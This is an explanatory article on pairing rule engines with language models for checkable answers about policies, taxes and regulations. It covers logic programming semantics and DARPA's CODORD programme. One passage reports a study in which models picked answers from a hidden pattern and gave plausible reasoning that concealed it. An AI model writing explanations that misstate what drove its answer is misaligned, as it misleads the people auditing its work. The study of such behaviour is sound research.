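# Combining Logic Rule Engines with Large Language Models for Question Answering with Checkable Assurance

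## What rule engines, language models and assurance are

A rule engine is a program that derives conclusions from facts and if-then rules by fixed, stated principles of inference. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text that produces new text in response to a user's input. Researchers combine the two to answer questions about taxes, government services and other matters governed by written rules, in a way that other people can check. Usually, the language model turns ordinary sentences into formal rules and facts, and the rule engine works out the answer from these and records its steps.

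Suppose an airline's refund policy has three sentences:

1. The airline owes a refund to a passenger whose flight it cancels.
2. The airline does not owe a refund to a passenger who accepts a rebooking. This overrides sentence 1.
3. The airline owes a refund to a passenger whose rebooked flight arrives more than three hours late. This overrides sentence 2.

The airline cancelled Ana's flight. She accepted a rebooking and arrived four hours late. Does the airline owe her a refund?

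It does, because sentence 1 grants the refund, sentence 2 withdraws it and sentence 3 restores it. Both kinds of program can reach this answer, but in very different ways.

A language model can work on the policy and Ana's story as written in English. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each fragment that might come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. A current model will almost certainly reply that the airline owes Ana a refund, and will add an explanation that mentions sentence 3. The explanation may help a reader, but it is not a proof, because it is generated by the same calculation as the answer and no fixed principle of inference connects the two. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, point out that a model's written reasoning has a looser causal connection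 to its answer than a program's steps have to its output, and that it can badly mislead people who try to audit it.

A rule engine cannot run the policy in English, so someone must first write the three sentences and Ana's case as a logic program, which is a set of facts and rules in a formal language that the engine can run. Many engines then work backwards from the question. To show that the airline owes Ana a refund under sentence 3, the engine must show that she accepted a rebooking and that the new flight arrived more than three hours late. It finds the rebooking among the recorded facts, checks that four hours is more than three, and confirms that no other sentence overrides sentence 3. It then outputs "yes", along with these steps if the user wants them.

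### Facts, rules and what follows from them

A fact is a simple statement about the case, with no conditions attached. Ana's case has three: the airline cancelled her flight, she accepted a rebooking, and her rebooked flight arrived four hours late. A rule has a conclusion and one or more conditions. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, write rules in the form "A if B₁ and B₂ … and Bₙ", and sentence 3 fits that form easily:

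> the airline owes X a refund
> if X accepted a rebooking
> and X's rebooked flight arrived H hours late
> and H is more than 3

The variables X and H stand for any passenger and any number of hours, so one rule covers every passenger. Sentences 1 and 2 are defeasible rules, which hold by default unless an exception or a higher-priority rule overrides them. A query is a statement that the engine has to prove from the facts and rules. In this example, the query is that the airline owes Ana a refund.

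Facts and rules entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation where they are all true. The rule above and the last two of Ana's facts entail that the airline owes her a refund, because they cannot all be true unless it does. They do not entail that she had a window seat, even if she did. Defeasible rules need a more careful definition, because a new fact can remove an old conclusion. Someone who knows only about the cancellation should conclude that Ana gets a refund, then drop that conclusion on learning of the rebooking.

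A formal semantics gives the more careful definition. It is a mathematical account of what each expression means and which conclusions follow from a given set of expressions. The word "overrides" shows why one is needed. A simple semantics might accept a rule's conclusion when the rule's conditions hold and no overriding rule's conditions do. Under that definition, only sentence 3 supports Ana's refund. A different semantics might reinstate sentence 1 once sentence 3 overrides sentence 2, so that sentences 1 and 3 both support the refund. Ana gets her money either way, but the two definitions could give different answers in a longer policy, and readers can seldom tell from an English text which one its drafters had in mind.

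A rule engine's procedure is sound if it derives only what the facts and rules entail. An engine that applied sentence 1 and never looked for exceptions would be unsound, because it would conclude that rebooked passengers who arrived on time were due refunds. A sound procedure may still fail to derive everything the rules entail; logicians call a procedure that does so complete. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, sometimes loops forever and never reaches a conclusion that its rules entail, as Sergot and colleagues acknowledged.

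A derivation is the chain of facts and rule applications that leads to an answer. In Ana's derivation, she accepted a rebooking, her flight arrived four hours late, four is more than three, and no rule overrides sentence 3, so the airline owes her a refund. Anyone who knows the semantics can check the derivation line by line without trusting the engine that produced it.

### Assurance and the three claims behind an answer

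The word "assurance" comes from engineering and computer security. One of the definitions in *Security Assurance*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, is roughly good reason to believe that a system meets, or will meet, a claim about its security or privacy. The US defence research agency DARPA funds work on turning English into logic through a programme called CODORD. Its page on the programme, *Disruption Opportunity*, explains "high assurance" as "verifiability/explainability and correctness". For question answering, assurance is evidence, which someone else can check, that an answer is correct under stated assumptions.

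Those assumptions are easy to overlook. The statement that the airline owes Ana a refund depends on three separate claims:

1. The answer follows from the formal rules and facts.
2. The formal rules mean what the policy text means.
3. The policy text is the one in force, and the recorded facts are true.

A derivation establishes only the first.

The second claim can be false even when every step of the derivation is correct. Neither Sentence 3 nor the rule above mentions cancellation, so the engine would conclude that a passenger who changed flights by choice and landed late gets a refund, which the airline may not have intended. The policy also does not define "late". Ana's new flight may have landed on schedule but four hours after her original flight was due. A translation is faithful if the formal expression is true in exactly the situations where the source sentence is true on an admissible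 reading, and someone has to decide which readings are admissible.

Sergot and colleagues met this problem when they turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program. Their early rules treated "x is a parent of y" as a timeless relation. Under later sections of the act, however, whether someone counts as a parent can depend on the date. A man counts as the father only of his legitimate children, a child can become legitimate when its parents marry, and in some circumstances a parent who dies before the birth still qualifies. Sergot and colleagues had to add a date to the relation and revise every rule that used it. Derivations from the early version would have been valid, but some of their conclusions would have been wrong about British law. They compared their rules to mathematical axioms. A mathematician can derive theorems from axioms rigorously, but "there is no correspondingly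 rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves", and they saw no alternative to trial and error.

The same condition applies when a language model writes the rules. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) describe the reasoning in *Logic-LM* as guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". The guarantee covers only the reasoning done after the model translates the problem into logic, and that translation is the step most prone to error.

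Testing can supply some evidence for the second claim. Grosof (2024), in *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*, the slides that introduced the DARPA programme, treats the automated reasoning as fully verifiable and describes a test of the rules instead. Evaluators were to run chosen queries on rules that software had generated from English and on rules that specialists had written by hand, then compare how often each set gave correct answers. In the first year, the generated rules were allowed up to three times as many errors as the handwritten ones; by the end of the second, they had to do at least as well. The test is sensible, but it provides little evidence about queries that nobody thought to include, and the generated rules could pass it while making as many errors as the specialists' rules.

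Logic cannot establish the third claim. The airline may have replaced its policy last month, or a clerk may have typed "4" for a flight that was two hours late. An engine cannot detect either problem unless the program also contains something that conflicts with the error.

### From Prolog to language models

One of the original aims of logic programming was to answer questions in ordinary language. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) traces Prolog to Alain Colmerauer, a computer scientist in Marseille who wanted people to be able to converse with machines. Colmerauer had already built a system that translated Canadian weather reports from English into French. In the summer of 1971 he invited Robert Kowalski, who worked on automatic theorem proving, and the two found that a general proof procedure could parse sentences if the grammar was written as logical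 clauses. A year later they found that such a procedure could also run programs written as logical clauses. Philippe Roussel wrote the first Prolog system in 1972. Kowalski and Maarten van Emden defined the modern semantics of such programs in 1976. In 1978 Keith Clark gave a mathematical justification for negation as failure, the practice of treating a statement as false when the engine cannot derive it from what is recorded.

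The lawyer Layman Allen argued in 1957 that symbolic logic could help people draft and interpret legal documents, and in the 1970s the program TAXMAN applied rules to corporate tax law. Builders of other expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, struggled to extract knowledge that their specialists had never put into words. Builders of legal systems largely avoided this problem because the rules were already written in statutes.

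The British Nationality Act became the best-known case. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages during July and August 1983 without expert legal help. By December a self-contained part of about 150 rules ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory; the complete act came to about 500 rules. In the printed demonstration, a user asks whether a baby named Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program requests the facts it lacks, such as Peter's date of birth and his father's name. Typing "why" at a request shows the rule the program is trying to apply, and typing "how" after the answer shows the derivation, which the user can expand step by step. Sergot and colleagues also proposed uses outside the law, such as drafting and applying an airline's ticket refund rules. Similar work followed on Canadian income tax, and later on the French tax code.

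All of this required people who could write logic. One response was controlled English, a restricted form of English with fixed grammar and vocabulary. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) describes 100 such languages, the earliest from 1930. Many serve only to make manuals clearer or easier to translate, and *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) notes that not all have a formal semantics. The same work names Attempto Controlled English, from the University of Zurich, as the first that a program could translate into first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics.

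*Attempto*, by Schwitter and Fuchs, allows verbs only in the active voice, the present tense and the third person. Its program translates the text into logic and then into Prolog, and shows the writer a paraphrase of the reading it has chosen. One example, about a cash machine called SimpleMat, is "The customer enters a card and a personal code that SimpleMat checks." The program takes this to mean that the machine checks the code but not the card, so a writer who meant both has to rewrite the sentence. The paraphrase is an early, practical safeguard for the second claim, though it depends on the writer reading it closely.

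*Logical English* (Kowalski, 2020) takes the language of law as its model and bans pronouns, so a writer introduces a thing as "a transaction" and refers back to it as "the transaction". *Rulelog* (Grosof, Kifer and Fodor) mixes controlled English phrases into a richer rule language with defeasible rules and explanations in English.

Controlled English made rules easier to read, but people still had to write them. Grosof estimated that a tested rule cost between 100 and 10,000 dollars and took days to months. Programs that could translate unrestricted English were brittle by comparison. *An ASP-based Approach to Answering Natural Language Questions for Texts* (Pendharkar, Basu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that used a grammatical parser and a dictionary database to turn passages into logic programs. When a query failed, the system dropped some of the query's conditions, tried again,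 and marked the result as "likely", "possible" or "guess".

Two years later the same laboratory, at the University of Texas at Dallas, used a language model for the translation. In *Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming*, Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained versions of GPT-3 to turn short questions about everyday physics into logical statements. A rule engine then derived the answers using handwritten rules about friction, heat and speed. On the test questions, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 63.5% when it answered directly to 85.2% with the engine. The larger model scored 90.5% both ways, so the engine added a derivation but did not improve accuracy. The researchers could inspect the intermediate statements and trace some of the errors to the translation, where the model had sometimes written a property such as "smoke"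 when the rules recognised only "heat". Those errors were failures of the second claim and did not come from the engine's reasoning.

In work from 2026, the language model writes the rules as well as the facts. *NeSy-RAG* (2026) instructs the model to turn the text of a website into a complete Prolog program about users' rights and the government services open to them. Users then describe their situation through yes-or-no facts, such as whether they are minors or live in the United Kingdom. *DeonticBench* (2026), a set of test questions about rules, includes a reference Prolog program for each question, which researchers can compare with the program a model writes.

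## Why pair a rule engine with a language model

The case for combining the two kinds of program rests on four premises:

1. Some questions need answers that an outsider can audit.
2. A language model's written reasoning is not a proof of its answer.
3. A rule engine supplies proofs, but only from rules that specialists have written by hand, at great expense.
4. Language models can now do much of that writing.

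The fullest statement of this case comes from CODORD, a programme DARPA launched in September 2024 to turn English into logic. Its manager, Benjamin Grosof, previously ran a company that sold a rule engine.

### Questions that need an audit trail

DARPA's *Teaching AI What it Should and Shouldn't Do* (2024), which announced the programme, gives two examples. In one, a bank's compliance officer asks whether a transaction of a certain size with another bank would be legal. In the other, a Marine colonel imagines letting software draft orders, but first wants assurance that they will follow the commander's intent and stay within legal and ethical limits. Both may later have to justify what they did, and a bare yes or no would not help them do so.

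Both examples call for deontic reasoning, or reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition. It needs more than the plain facts and rules of the airline example. The airline may be obliged to pay Ana within a week and still not pay, so a program has to distinguish what ought to happen from what does happen. For permissions, one of Grosof's examples has Colonel Smith permit Major Kinjay to air-drop equipment packages if a certain operation goes ahead. The logical version has to record who grants the permission, to whom, for what and on what condition, and allow for Smith revoking it.

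### What written reasoning can leave out

Current models usually write out reasoning before they answer. If that text reliably recorded what produced the answer, an auditor could just read it, and a rule engine would add little.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models a few worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always first, then asked them new questions. The models tended to pick the first option even when it was wrong, and they justified it with plausible reasoning that didn't mention the pattern. An auditor who read only that reasoning would have missed what drove the answer. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, so it does not show how often current models do this.

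A language model can also reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. In *LOGicalThought*, Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about contracts, tax, clinical trials and the rules of Dungeons & Dragons, and examined the cases where two methods gave different answers. When the models reasoned step by step in English, the reasoning was correct but the final answer was wrong in 41% of these cases. The figure is rough, because another language model judged the reasoning, and it applies only to cases where the methods disagreed. A rule engine's derivation cannot have this mismatch, because its last line is the answer.

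### The cost of writing rules by hand

Grosof's main practical example, described in *New Wave KRR* (Grosof, 2016), is a pilot on Regulation W, a US Federal Reserve rule that limits the dollar amount of transactions between banks and their affiliates. Coherent Knowledge, the company Grosof led at the time, wrote the regulation as a logic program in a project for a trade association, the EDM Council. The other partners were the bank Wells Fargo, the research institute SRI International and an Irish centre for compliance technology.

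The program checks whether the other party is an affiliate of the bank, whether the regulation covers this kind of transaction, and whether the amount is within the limit. One rule calculates the limit for a single affiliate as a percentage of the bank's capital stock and surplus. If these total $50 million and the percentage is 10, the limit is $5 million. In the demonstration, the program concluded that the regulation prohibited a proposed transaction because the amount was too large. The user could expand each conclusion to read the reasons for it in English, including why the limit for all affiliates together was $10 million.

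In 2024 Grosof said the program was roughly 1,000 times as fast as manual work, at a millionth of the cost. These figures apply to each additional question once the rules exist, so they exclude the cost of writing the rules. They also come from the developer. Coherent Knowledge's *Presentations and Publications* lists Grosof and six colleagues as presenters of the work at a 2015 conference. In 2016 Grosof called the pilot "successful and touted", but his slides contain no error rate or count of the transactions the program handled.

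Nine years after that conference, Grosof still regarded the pilot as the state of the art. He blamed the lack of progress on knowledge authoring, the work of writing, testing and revising rules. By his own estimate, each tested assertion costs $100 to $10,000, so the 500 or so rules of the British Nationality Act program would cost between $50,000 and $5 million. *De Jure* (Guliani, Gill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the investment company Vanguard, describes the same problem, calling the conversion of regulations into machine-readable rules "a costly, expert-intensive process".

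Most of the cost is skilled labour. A knowledge engineer with years of training in logic and programming has to learn the subject from experts, who usually cannot write logic themselves. Together they then test the rules and correct mistakes, and one round is seldom enough. Colonel Smith's order shows one reason why. The English sentence permits the air drop if the operation goes ahead, but Grosof's logical version also confines the drop to one numbered sector of a map. Whoever wrote the rule must have taken that condition from somewhere else, and a translator who had only the sentence would have left it out.

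### CODORD's plan and targets

Grosof plans to use each program for the job he thinks it does well. In his slides, he advises teams not to rely on language models for reasoning and to use them "for their strengths – in language translation". A person types a sentence or short passage in English, the software generates one or a few logical expressions, and people review, test and correct them. A rule engine then does all the reasoning. CODORD funds research only on generating the expressions. It lets an author reword the English and run the software again, but leaves all other revision to people.

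By 2024, language models wrote useful code in ordinary programming languages, and Grosof expected some of that skill to carry over to logic. He also expected logic to be harder, because there are far fewer examples to train on and each rule depends heavily on its context. Translating logic into English is easier than the reverse, so one remedy he suggested was to generate logical expressions, have software put them into English in several wordings, and train a model to translate the English back into logic.

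Grosof's solicitation, the document that set the terms for teams applying to the programme, has four requirements for the logical language:

- It must express exceptions, and the beliefs, intentions, obligations and permissions of several parties.
- The time that reasoning takes must grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, even in the worst case.
- Every answer must come with a full proof that people without training in logic can follow.
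- Mature open-source software must already exist for it.

With such a language, the solicitation holds, reasoning can be more than 99% correct. Grosof's slides put it at ">>99%", or far above 99%. This is a statement about what an engine can do with good rules, and it is not the mark that the teams have to reach. Their targets are relative to what specialists achieve by hand on the same problems:

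| Measure | End of first year | End of second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to the test queries | At most three times as many as with handwritten rules | No more than with handwritten rules |
| Share of the final logic sentences that software generated from English | 40% | 80% |
| Total labour, including revision | At most twice that of writing by hand | No more than that of writing by hand |

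If the handwritten rules gave 98% correct answers, a team could meet the first year's error target with 94%. The labour targets don't require any saving either. A method could meet them while taking twice as long as handwriting in the first year and just as long in the second. (Grosof's slides allow four times as long and then twice, but according to the slides, the solicitation takes precedence wherever the two differ.) The solicitation describes the aim as feasibility. Costs could still fall if people without training in logic did more of the work, since their time is cheaper, but the table has no target for that.

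An independent team runs the tests in at least three subject areas, which is a strength, but the tests are small. In Grosof's slides, the last evaluation covers 30 to 100 sentences that contain conditions, excluding simple facts and background knowledge.

### What the teams had reported by late 2026

The solicitation assumed that work would start in February 2025 and last two years. RTX BBN Technologies (2025), one of the contractors, announced its award only at the end of August 2025. In late November 2026, DARPA's programme page listed six papers from three teams, but no results against the error, automation or labour targets.

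RTX BBN is building DONATELLO, a system that translates regulations into logic with a person in the loop. Its partners are Johns Hopkins University and Stony Brook University, according to Stony Brook University's *CS Professor Joins DARPA Initiative to Use AI for Encoding Regulatory Language*. Paul Fodor, the Stony Brook professor on the project, also co-presented the Regulation W work. Four of the six papers come from this team, including Jurayj and colleagues' work on tax and *DeonticBench*. On the hardest tax calculations in *DeonticBench*, the best model was right less than half the time. SRI International, the third team, has an unpublished manuscript on translating regulations on a large scale when the software has incomplete or wrong information about the context.

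LOGicalThought, from the University of Southern California's team, comes closest to Grosof's plan but departs from it in the last step. A language model picks out the relevant parts of a text and writes them as a program for ErgoAI, the rule engine that grew out of Coherent Knowledge's product. A script corrects common syntax errors, and the system discards any fact or rule that still does not compile. The engine runs the queries, but the language model determines whether the statement in question follows, using the surviving program, the engine's answers and a structured summary of the text.

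Nananukul and colleagues report that this raised accuracy by about four percentage points on average over the best ordinary prompting method, but it gives up much of the assurance, because a language model again writes the final answer, which can differ from what the engine derived. Discarding rules is also a problem. If the rule for sentence 2 of the airline's policy failed to compile, the remaining program would grant a refund to every passenger whose flight the airline cancelled, including those who accepted a rebooking and arrived on time. Nananukul and colleagues recognise that discarding rules can remove important information, so they show the model the whole surviving program as well as the engine's answers, but this cannot restore a missing exception.

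LOGicalThought and DeonticBench measure how often a system answers correctly, but neither measures how long a specialist takes to produce a reliable set of rules with and without the software. Comparing those times would test the fourth premise most directly, and DARPA has not yet published that comparison.

Grosof has meanwhile started a second programme, CLARA, which aims to combine the two technologies more closely. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) contrasts logic that takes part in a model's training and predictions with logic "tacked onto" a model, which often means that the model sends requests to an outside reasoner. DARPA wants the first kind for CLARA, though many systems in this field use the second. It regards the two programmes as complementary and says neither depends on the other.

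### Whether language models can reason

Grosof also makes a stronger claim than any of the four premises. In his slides, he calls verifiable and extremely correct reasoning "unachievable" with machine learning, citing *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) by Zhang and colleagues. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on small logic problems. It solved nearly all new problems from the same generator but did much worse on problems of the same kind from a different one. They concluded that it had learned statistical regularities in the problems rather than how to reason. This is a good reason to distrust a high test score, but it is weak evidence about much larger models with different training, and results from October 2026 have superseded it.

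Those results concern 3-SAT, a problem in logic. A program receives a list of conditions about n statements, each of which may be true or false. Each condition has the form "A or B or C", where any of the three may be negated, and the program has to decide whether some combination of true and false satisfies every condition. There are 2ⁿ combinations. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the hypothesis as the claim that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its AI had refuted the hypothesis, and it published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, also with a Lean proof. An internal Claude model discovered an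 algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the combinations that satisfy every condition.

A program that produces such proofs can reason by any ordinary standard, so the claim that language models cannot reason is wrong. The solicitation's more careful claim holds up better. It describes language models as "fundamentally limited in their ability to reach a high degree of assurance in reasoning". Assurance means giving other people evidence that the reasoning is correct, and in these cases the evidence came from the proof checker. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter how the model found the proof, and nobody has to believe the model's own account. A powerful but fallible model is safe to use when a simple and reliable program checks its work. This is a reason to pair a language model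 with such a program, though with a different division of labour from Grosof's, since the model can now do some of the reasoning too.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem as people understand it. Anthropic had AI models compare the formal and printed versions of its 3-SAT proof, according to a passage of its paper quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). In mathematics this task can be small, because a reader who trusts the checker needs to compare only the statement and its definitions. A theorem may take a few lines to state even if its proof runs to hundreds of pages. With a law or a policy, every rule is part of the statement, so the text that people have to compare grows with the regulation, however short the derivation is.

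### A strong model without a rule engine

If models can reason this well, an organisation might do better to skip the logic program and give a model the policy, the question and some ordinary software tools. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from research funded by CODORD itself. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the text of a statute in a file and let models search it with standard commands, read selected passages and run calculations in Python, without a rule engine. GPT-5.2 got 60% of DeonticBench's hard tax calculations right this way, up from 30% when it received the whole statute at once.

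That is far from 99%, but the test probably understates what such a system can do. Dou and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its extended reasoning switched off, and stronger models have since appeared. The engine seems to add less accuracy as models improve. In the LOGicalThought tests, the weaker models tended to gain the most, and OpenAI's o3-mini did slightly better on the contract and tax questions with just a few worked examples than with the engine. Rajasekharan and colleagues' larger model also gained no accuracy from an engine in 2023.

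The model can also be cheaper. Suppose a policy needs 100 rules at $1,000 each. If a model that searches the text costs 50 cents more per question than the engine, the rules save money only after 200,000 questions. Breaking even takes more questions if a language model has to turn each customer's story into facts before the engine can start. It also takes more if the policy changes often, because the rules need new tests each time, while the search method only needs a file replaced.

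Tools do not help every model, however. In the same experiments, a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34% to 11% on the tax calculations when it had to search for itself. Some open models used about four times as much text per question as the leading ones, and much of that text led to wrong answers. Dou and colleagues warn against letting current models decide legal or tax matters on their own, with or without tools.

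A system of this kind also logs which passages the model opened, and a reviewer can rerun its calculations. This is better evidence than an explanation written after the fact, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the logged passages or that the model opened every exception that mattered. An airline answering routine refund questions may accept that risk, but a bank that has to show a regulator why a payment was legal would need someone to work through the regulation again, which is the work a derivation is meant to save.

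## How a rule engine derives and justifies an answer

A derivation can spare someone a second reading of a regulation only if that person knows how the engine built it and what its "yes" or "no" means. The airline's refund policy is short enough to show both in full. Together with Ana's three facts, it becomes this logic program:

```
cancelled(ana).
rebooked(ana).
hours_late(ana, 4).

refund(X) if cancelled(X) and not rebooked(X).
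refund(X) if rebooked(X) and hours_late(X, H) and H > 3.
```

`refund(X)` means "the airline owes X a refund". The last two lines are the cancellation rule and the lateness rule. Sentence 2 of the policy, which denies a refund to passengers who accept a rebooking, appears only as the condition "not rebooked(X)" in the cancellation rule.

### Running Ana's query

The query is `refund(ana)`. An engine that works like Prolog handles it in four steps:

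1. It looks for a rule whose head, the part before "if", matches the query. The head of the cancellation rule matches once the engine sets X to Ana.
2. The conditions of that rule become sub-goals, which are smaller queries. The engine finds `cancelled(ana)` among the facts. To test "not rebooked(ana)", it tries to prove `rebooked(ana)` and succeeds, so the negated condition fails and the cancellation rule fails with it.
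3. The engine backs up and tries the lateness rule, again with X set to Ana. It finds `rebooked(ana)` among the facts, matches `hours_late(ana, H)` by setting H to 4, and confirms that 4 is more than 3.
4. No sub-goals remain, so it answers "yes" and returns the derivation:

```
refund(ana)              lateness rule, X = ana, H = 4
    rebooked(ana)        fact
    hours_late(ana, 4)   fact
    4 > 3                arithmetic
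```

The derivation omits the failed attempt at the cancellation rule, which an auditor may well want to see.

If a clerk deletes the record of the late arrival, the lateness rule fails too and the answer becomes "no". If the clerk then deletes the rebooking, the cancellation rule succeeds and the answer is "yes" again. Restoring the rebooking changes the answer back to "no". This kind of reasoning, in which a new fact can remove an old conclusion, is called non-monotonic. Mathematical proof is monotonic because a theorem stays proved whatever axioms someone adds.

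### Least models and negation as failure

There is no dispute about what follows from a program without "not". Take an airline's route network:

```
flight(oslo, rome).
flight(rome, cairo).
flight(cairo, oslo).

connects(X, Y) if flight(X, Y).
connects(X, Y) if connects(X, Z) and flight(Z, Y).
```

A rule engine can find everything that follows from its facts and rules by starting with a collection of the facts, adding each conclusion whose conditions are already in the collection, and repeating until nothing new appears. Here the result contains the three flights and nine connections, because a traveller can get from each city to all three, including back to the start.

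Logicians call this collection the least model of the program. A model is a set of statements that satisfies all the rules, and the least model is the one that every other model contains. A set that also included a connection from Oslo to Madrid would satisfy the rules, but that connection is not in the least model because nothing in the program supports it.

Adding "not" can leave a program without a least model. Suppose the airline cancelled Ben's flight and has recorded nothing else about him. Two minimal sets of statements obey the refund rules. In one, the airline owes Ben a refund, and in the other, Ben accepted a rebooking that nobody recorded, so the airline owes him no refund. Neither set contains the other, so neither is a least model. In *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model*, Lifschitz discusses a program with the same structure and calls its two minimal models "good" and "bad".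 The bad one matches neither what the programmer intended nor what Prolog does.

Negation as failure selects the good model. The engine tries to prove that Ben accepted a rebooking, fails, and treats the statement as false. This relies on the closed-world assumption that any statement the engine cannot derive is false. The assumption is reasonable for an airline's own bookings but risky where records are incomplete, and handling missing facts is a separate problem.

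Prolog's negation can also miss correct answers when a rule's conditions are in the wrong order. Suppose the cancellation rule puts "not rebooked(X)" before its other condition, and someone asks which passengers are due a refund. Prolog reaches the negated condition before X has a value, so it tests whether anyone accepted a rebooking. Ana did, so the rule fails and Prolog doesn't list Ben. ErgoAI, the engine that several CODORD teams use, avoids this by postponing a negated condition until its variables have values, as Kifer and Swift (2026) explain in *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System*.

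### Rules that depend on each other

In the refund program, `refund` depends on `rebooked`, but not vice versa. An engine can therefore evaluate the statements in layers, finishing each one before using its negation. Logicians call such programs stratified. The main semantics give the same results for stratified programs but differ on programs in which statements depend on each other's negations. *Founded Semantics and Constraint Semantics of Logic Rules* (2016) notes that these programs have no universally accepted semantics and names two dominant ones, the well-founded semantics and the stable model semantics.

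Suppose Ana has two travel insurance policies, and each pays only if the other does not. With p for "the first insurer pays" and q for "the second insurer pays", the program is:

```
p if not q.
q if not p.
```

Ordinary Prolog loops forever on a query about p, because to prove p it must try and fail to prove q, and trying to prove q makes it try to prove p again.

The well-founded semantics sorts statements into true, false and undefined. *Interdefinability of Defeasible Logic and Logic Programming under the Well-Founded Semantics* (Maier, 2011) describes the procedure, which starts with every statement undefined and works in rounds. In each round, a statement becomes true if some rule for it has only true conditions, where "not q" counts as true once q is false. A group of statements is unfounded, and becomes false, if every rule for any of its members has a condition that is already false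 or is itself in the group. The procedure stops when a round changes nothing.

In Ben's case, the first round makes his cancellation true and his rebooking false, because no fact or rule supports the rebooking. The second round makes the refund true. In the insurance program, p and q both stay undefined. Neither is known to be false, so neither rule can make its conclusion true. They aren't unfounded, because each still has a rule that might apply.

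The well-founded semantics also uses unfounded groups to reject claims that support only each other. In the route program, Madrid has no flights, but the claims that it connects to Oslo, Rome and Cairo would each follow from one of the others. Nothing else supports them, so all three are false. Clark's completion, an older definition, replaces "if" with "if and only if", which cannot rule out such circular support.

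The stable model semantics tests whole sets of statements instead. Guess a set, delete every rule that negates a member of it, and strike out the remaining "not" conditions. This leaves a program without negation, which has a least model. The guess is a stable model if it equals that least model. There are four guesses for the insurance program:

| Guess | What remains of the program | Its least model | Stable? |
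|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pays | p. q. | p and q | No |
| Only the first pays | p. | p | Yes |
| Only the second pays | q. | q | Yes |
| Both pay | Nothing | Empty | No |

So the program has two stable models, and one insurer pays in each. An engine can report everything that is true in at least one model (brave reasoning) or only what is true in all of them (cautious reasoning).

Suppose we add two rules, one for each insurer, by which Ana gets her money if that insurer pays. Cautious reasoning concludes that she gets it, because she does in both models. The well-founded semantics leaves this conclusion undefined, as it does p and q. It is weaker in this sense, but according to *On the existence of stable models of non-stratified logic programs*, whatever is true or false in the well-founded model has the same value in every stable model. If nothing is undefined, the well-founded model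 is also the only stable model (*Minimum Model Semantics for Logic Programs with Negation-as-Failure*).

The weaker, well-founded semantics has an advantage in a long policy because every program has exactly one well-founded model, while some have no stable model. In *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020) add the rule "r if not r" to the program about p and q. The rule contradicts itself and leaves the whole program without a stable model, even for queries unrelated to r. One badly drafted rule about baggage could therefore block every answer about refunds. Under the well-founded semantics, the contradiction would make only r and whatever depends on it undefined. However, losing all stable models alerts the programmer to the defect, which could go unnoticed under the well-founded semantics if nobody asked about r.

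### Tabling

Even without negation, a circular rule can make Prolog loop forever. When asked whether Oslo connects to Madrid in the route program, Prolog keeps going from Oslo to Rome to Cairo and back to Oslo, and never returns an answer.

Tabling prevents this by storing the answers to each sub-goal in a table. When the same sub-goal comes up again, the engine takes answers from the table instead of starting a new search. The table for "where does Oslo connect to?" fills with Rome, Cairo and Oslo. The next answer would be Rome, which is already there, so the engine closes the table and reports that Oslo does not connect to Madrid. The stored answers also save work when several rules need the same sub-goal.

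To handle negation, the engine also tracks which sub-goals depend on each other, as Kifer and Swift describe. If a group of sub-goals has no possible answers left and its members depend on each other only through positive conditions, all of them are false. If the circular dependency includes a "not", the engine sets the negated conditions aside and continues with the rest of the rules. Any conclusion that still depends on a condition it set aside is undefined. For the insurance program, the engine sets aside "not q" and "not p", has nothing left to evaluate, and returns p and q as undefined instead of looping.

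### Priorities and argumentation theories

The refund program hides sentence 2 inside the cancellation rule. Each new exception would mean editing old rules, and a lawyer comparing the program with the policy could not do so sentence by sentence. ErgoAI allows one rule for each sentence, with separate lines for the priorities:

```
@{cancellation}  refund(?X) :- cancelled(?X).
@{rebooking}     \neg refund(?X) :- rebooked(?X).
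@{lateness}      refund(?X) :- rebooked(?X), hours_late(?X, ?H), ?H > 3.

\overrides(rebooking, cancellation).
\overrides(lateness, rebooking).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a question mark introduces a variable. A tag in braces makes a rule defeasible, while a rule without a tag is strict. The rebooking rule uses `\neg` to conclude that the airline does not owe a refund, which is stronger than failing to prove that it does.

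An argumentation theory is a set of general rules for when one defeasible rule defeats another. ErgoAI supplies about a dozen such theories and implicitly adds the condition "this rule is not defeated" to every tagged rule. Priorities thus reduce to negation as failure, and the argumentation theory is a logic program that the engine runs along with the policy.

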